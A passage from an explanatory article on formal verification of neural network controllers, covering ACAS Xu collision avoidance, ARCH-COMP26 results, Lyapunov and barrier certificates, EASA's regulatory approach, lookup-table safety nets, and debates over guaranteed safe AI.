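Bak and Tran could also prove the rounded system safe, but only with a tighter restriction on the aircraft's own speed. The analysis they present checks for collisions once a second. At 1,940 feet per second, two aircraft can cross the near-collision zone in about half a second, so the analysis could miss a pass that happens between two checks. They say known methods would extend the analysis to continuous time.

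The method only has to run the networks, so their size and layer types don't matter. But it needs a small number of state variables, or the grid becomes too large.

### The 2026 ARCH competition

Most closed-loop tools work forwards from a box of possible states. They bound the network's outputs over that box, then use the equations of motion to enclose every state the machine could reach by the next decision. They then repeat this from the new set. Each round adds some overestimation, and after many rounds the set may be too large to prove anything.

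ARCH-COMP, a yearly event for verifying systems that combine software with physical motion, has a category for neural controllers. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) presents results from four tools on 12 benchmarks. The table shows six of the tasks and the three tools that attempted the most.

| Task | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car keeps a safe distance for 5 seconds after the car ahead brakes | proved, 3 s | proved, 3 s | proved, 0.5 s |
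| Double pendulum stays within limits for 1 second | unsettled | proved, 67 s | proved, 825 s |
| Quadrotor reaches its target altitude within 5 seconds | proved, 33 s | proved, 3,466 s | unsettled |
| Aeroplane stays within limits for 2 seconds | violated | violated | violated |
| Spacecraft obeys a speed limit while docking | unsettled | no result | unsettled |
| Cart balances a pole | proved for a smaller starting region | unsettled | no result |

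The proofs cover narrow conditions. In the car task, the car's own speed starts between 30 and 30.2. For the cart, CORA had to shrink the starting region to 40% of its width in each of four dimensions, or about 2.6% of its volume. No controller has more than a thousand neurons. The set of solved tasks has hardly changed since 2025, although JuliaReach became several times faster on some of them.

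The results also depend on how each tool models the control loop. Three tools proved that the controller of a single pendulum meets its specification, while the fourth, immrax, found a violation. These answers can both be right because the first three tools assume that the network updates its output every 0.05 seconds and holds it in between, while immrax assumes that it updates continuously. The report is inconsistent about another benchmark, attitude control, for which immrax's results table lists a violation but the text says that the tool verified the property.

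VerticalCAS, the competition benchmark most similar to ACAS Xu, advises a pilot to climb or descend. The intruder starts 129 to 133 feet below, and the pilot's aircraft is descending towards it. The property requires a vertical separation of more than 100 feet after each of the next ten seconds. If the pilot always responds with the middle of the permitted accelerations, the property holds at initial descent rates of 19.5 and 22.5 feet per second and fails at 25.5 and 28.5. If the pilot always picks the acceleration that brings the aircraft closer together, the property holds only at 19.5, so the result at 22.5 depends on which acceleration the pilot chooses.

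At the two faster rates, no advisory from the network could have prevented the violations. If an aircraft starts 129 feet above the intruder, descending at 25.5 feet per second, and accelerates upward at 10.7 feet per second squared, the strongest acceleration in the benchmark, the separation is still only 108.9 feet after one second and 99.5 feet after two.

A violation also doesn't mean a collision. The aircraft start 25 seconds away from meeting horizontally, so they are still 15 seconds away when the ten seconds end. A proof doesn't cover those last 15 seconds, when a collision could happen. Someone who reads only "collision avoidance: verified" or "collision avoidance: falsified" would draw the wrong conclusion from either.

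### Lyapunov and barrier certificates

Most of the ARCH proofs cover only a few seconds of the machine's operation. A certificate function can remove this time limit. A Lyapunov function assigns each state a number that is zero at the goal, positive elsewhere, and smaller after every step, so the machine must approach the goal. A barrier certificate describes a region that contains all the starting states and none of the unsafe ones, and that the machine can never leave. In either case, the solver checks only a single step, and the result for all later steps follows by induction.

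Suppose a network corrects a position error x once a second, and the next error is x + u(x). The network is u(x) = ½·ReLU(−x) − ½·ReLU(x), which removes half the error. For V, take a second small network, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which equals |x|. The query asks whether V can fail to fall by more than 0.01:

- 0.1 ≤ x ≤ 10 or −10 ≤ x ≤ −0.1
- x′ = x + u(x)
- V(x′) ≥ V(x) − 0.01

Since x′ is half of x, the last line requires |x| ≤ 0.02, which the first line excludes. The query is UNSAT, so any error of up to 10 eventually drops below 0.1. The query leaves out smaller errors because V can't keep falling at the goal itself. A second query, with V(x) ≤ 0.1 and V(x′) > 0.1, is also UNSAT, so the error then stays small and the region V(x) ≤ 0.1 works as a barrier.

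Both u and V can be trained networks, so the solvers from earlier sections apply. Kaulen and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN's Clip-and-Verify technique speeds up stability queries of this kind. Finding a suitable V is often harder than checking it. When the solver returns a state where V rises, developers can add that state to the training data and try again.

The certificate removes the time limit, but the proof still assumes that the machine follows x′ = x + u(x). If wind can add 0.1 to the error every second, an error of 0.1 can grow to 0.15, and the second query has a solution.

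### What aviation regulators have done with such proofs

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the equipment maker Collins Aerospace tried formal methods (mathematical proof techniques of this kind) on a network that estimates how much longer mechanical bearings in airborne equipment will last. Maintenance crews use the estimates on the ground. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* summarises their April 2023 report. The project showed how formal methods, supported by statistics, could help check the network's stability, robustness and intended behaviour. They concluded that the tools needed further development before they could handle larger models.

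One aim of the project, according to a presentation by Cofer (2023), was to have formal methods recognised as an "anticipated means of compliance", a way of meeting a certification objective that EASA expects to accept. The second issue of EASA's concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, does this with reservations. It calls formal methods promising for robustness but says that they "appear to be limited to local evaluations". Its concrete suggestion is to use solvers, including MILP, to find inputs that fool the network and then retrain on them, which relies on SAT answers but not on UNSAT answers.

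Elsewhere, the paper requires applicants to verify that the trained model is stable throughout its operational design domain, the full range of conditions in which it is meant to work. Local robustness proofs also fall well short of this requirement, because even a thousand of them leave the space between their boxes unchecked.

EASA's concept paper is stricter about deployment than much of the research literature. Applicants have to identify every conversion and optimisation made after training and verify that none has harmed the model's properties, which EASA expects to require specialised methods such as formal methods. They also have to assess differences between the training and target platforms, unless they do all the verification on the target platform. The paper says that specific guidance for GPUs still has to be written.

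The paper does permit Winograd's method for convolutions, which was the most vulnerable to Jia and Rinard's attacks, if the applicant confirms that it doesn't change behaviour beyond agreed tolerances. The paper suggests checking, among other things, that the results on the same test data are the same, but an ordinary test set wouldn't contain the images those attacks used.

EASA's rules are still in development. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which it describes as a response to the EU's AI Act. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply these specifications to each area of aviation. In June 2026 EASA released a draft of the concept paper's third issue for comment. The draft adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that operate with little or no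 human involvement (EASA, 2026).

In a paper presented to Asia-Pacific regulators in September, EASA (2026) said that an AI-based tool needs qualification, the formal process of showing that a tool is reliable enough for its task, if people rely on its output without a full, independent check. With such a check, the tool may not need qualification. For neural network verifiers, the same reasoning would favour using a certificate and a trusted checker over trying to qualify a large, fast-changing solver.

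### Using the lookup table as the specification

In collision avoidance, unlike most applications, the networks are compressed copies of a lookup table, so the table can define the correct answer for every input it contains. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, use this to build a system whose errors are known in advance. They run the network on every entry in the table and store the entries it gets wrong. In operation, the system first looks for the current input among the stored entries and runs the network only if it finds no match.

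They tested the design on simplified open-source systems for horizontal and vertical avoidance. In the best configurations, the network reproduced at least 97% of the table. The combined system was smaller than the table by a factor of almost a thousand for horizontal avoidance and more than ten for vertical avoidance. The reduction matters because a current flight computer may have 512 megabytes of memory, far less than even a heavily reduced ACAS Xu table needs.

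The guarantee applies at the table's grid points, whereas an earlier version of the idea covered the space between them. Its developers divided a restricted set of encounters into 304,000 boxes and used a bound-propagation tool to check that the network agreed with the table throughout each box. They ran Reluplex and Planet on the boxes that this tool couldn't settle. Any box without a proof went into the stored part, so inconclusive answers increased memory use but didn't reduce safety.

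Both versions prove only agreement with the table, so they don't show that the table itself prevents collisions. The real tables may also be up to 10,000 times larger than the ones Christensen and colleagues compressed.

### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose a three-part framework for proving properties of much more capable AI systems. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world, and a safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in that world model. The guarantee can be a limit on the probability of harm rather than a proof that harm is impossible.

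This makes the last row of the table of assumptions an explicit part of the proof. That is attractive because, for ACAS Xu, the closed-loop analysis found collisions that checking properties of single decisions could not reveal.

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues that such proofs can't deliver strong guarantees about the physical world. A proof concerns symbols, so it is only as good as the model that connects them to reality, and no adequate model exists for the most worrying threats. Collision avoidance has a mild version of this problem. Its physics is well understood and its goal is easy to state, yet Bak and Tran had to assume that the intruder flies straight, and the VerticalCAS property left out horizontal distance. Specifying that a system that designs DNA sequences is "harmless to people" would require a model of how the human body responds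 to sequences that have never been made.

Scale is a separate objection, since the controllers and transformers in the verification competitions are tiny compared with large language models.

Progress in AI is more likely to overcome the second objection than the first. AI tools already help write verifiers and proofs, as they did for Vibecheck and Murray's Rocq theorems, and better tools could extend what solvers can handle. They might also draft world models, but a proof can't establish that a model matches the world. That requires measurements, and few may be possible for rare or unprecedented events.

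One reply is to leave the large system unverified and prove something about a small component that controls what it can do. Suppose a large network proposes an acceleration p for a car, and a simple filter calculates the highest safe value, c. The car receives

p − ReLU(p − c)

The result is the smaller of p and c, so it never exceeds c. The proof treats p as an arbitrary number, so it holds regardless of the first network's size or behavior. The lookup part of Christensen and colleagues' system works on a similar principle.

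The difficult part is then calculating c. A filter that assumes braking of 3 metres per second squared allows 37.5 metres to lose 15 metres per second. On ice, with braking of only 1 metre per second squared, the car needs 112.5 metres. Still, engineers can measure braking far more easily than they can model everything a large network might do. The approach suits systems whose dangerous outputs are easy to describe with numbers. For a chatbot, the filter would have to recognise harmful text, which is usually done with another neural network that has the same specification problem.

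Another reply is to shorten the proofs by first working out how the network computes its answer. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using small transformers they trained to pick the largest number in a short list. Four numbers with 64 possible values each give 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible lists. Running the model on all of them proves its exact accuracy, but this is infeasible for a language model because each extra word multiplies the number of inputs by the size of the vocabulary.

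The trained models paid most attention to the largest number and copied it to the output. A proof that uses this explanation can compare only 4,096 pairs of values, then bound how much the remaining attention could change the answer. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on 151 models. Shorter proofs required more understanding of the mechanism, and more accurate explanations gave tighter guarantees.

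These guarantees are lower bounds on average accuracy, so they allow some wrong answers, whereas an UNSAT answer rules out every violation in its region. The task also has an exact specification, unlike "give harmless advice". The main technical obstacle was the part of the network's behaviour that the explanation didn't cover. It looks like noise, and without a description of it, the proof has to use a worst-case bound at each step. The errors from these bounds add up, as the slack in a relaxation does over many layers, and Gross and colleagues identify this as a key challenge for the method.
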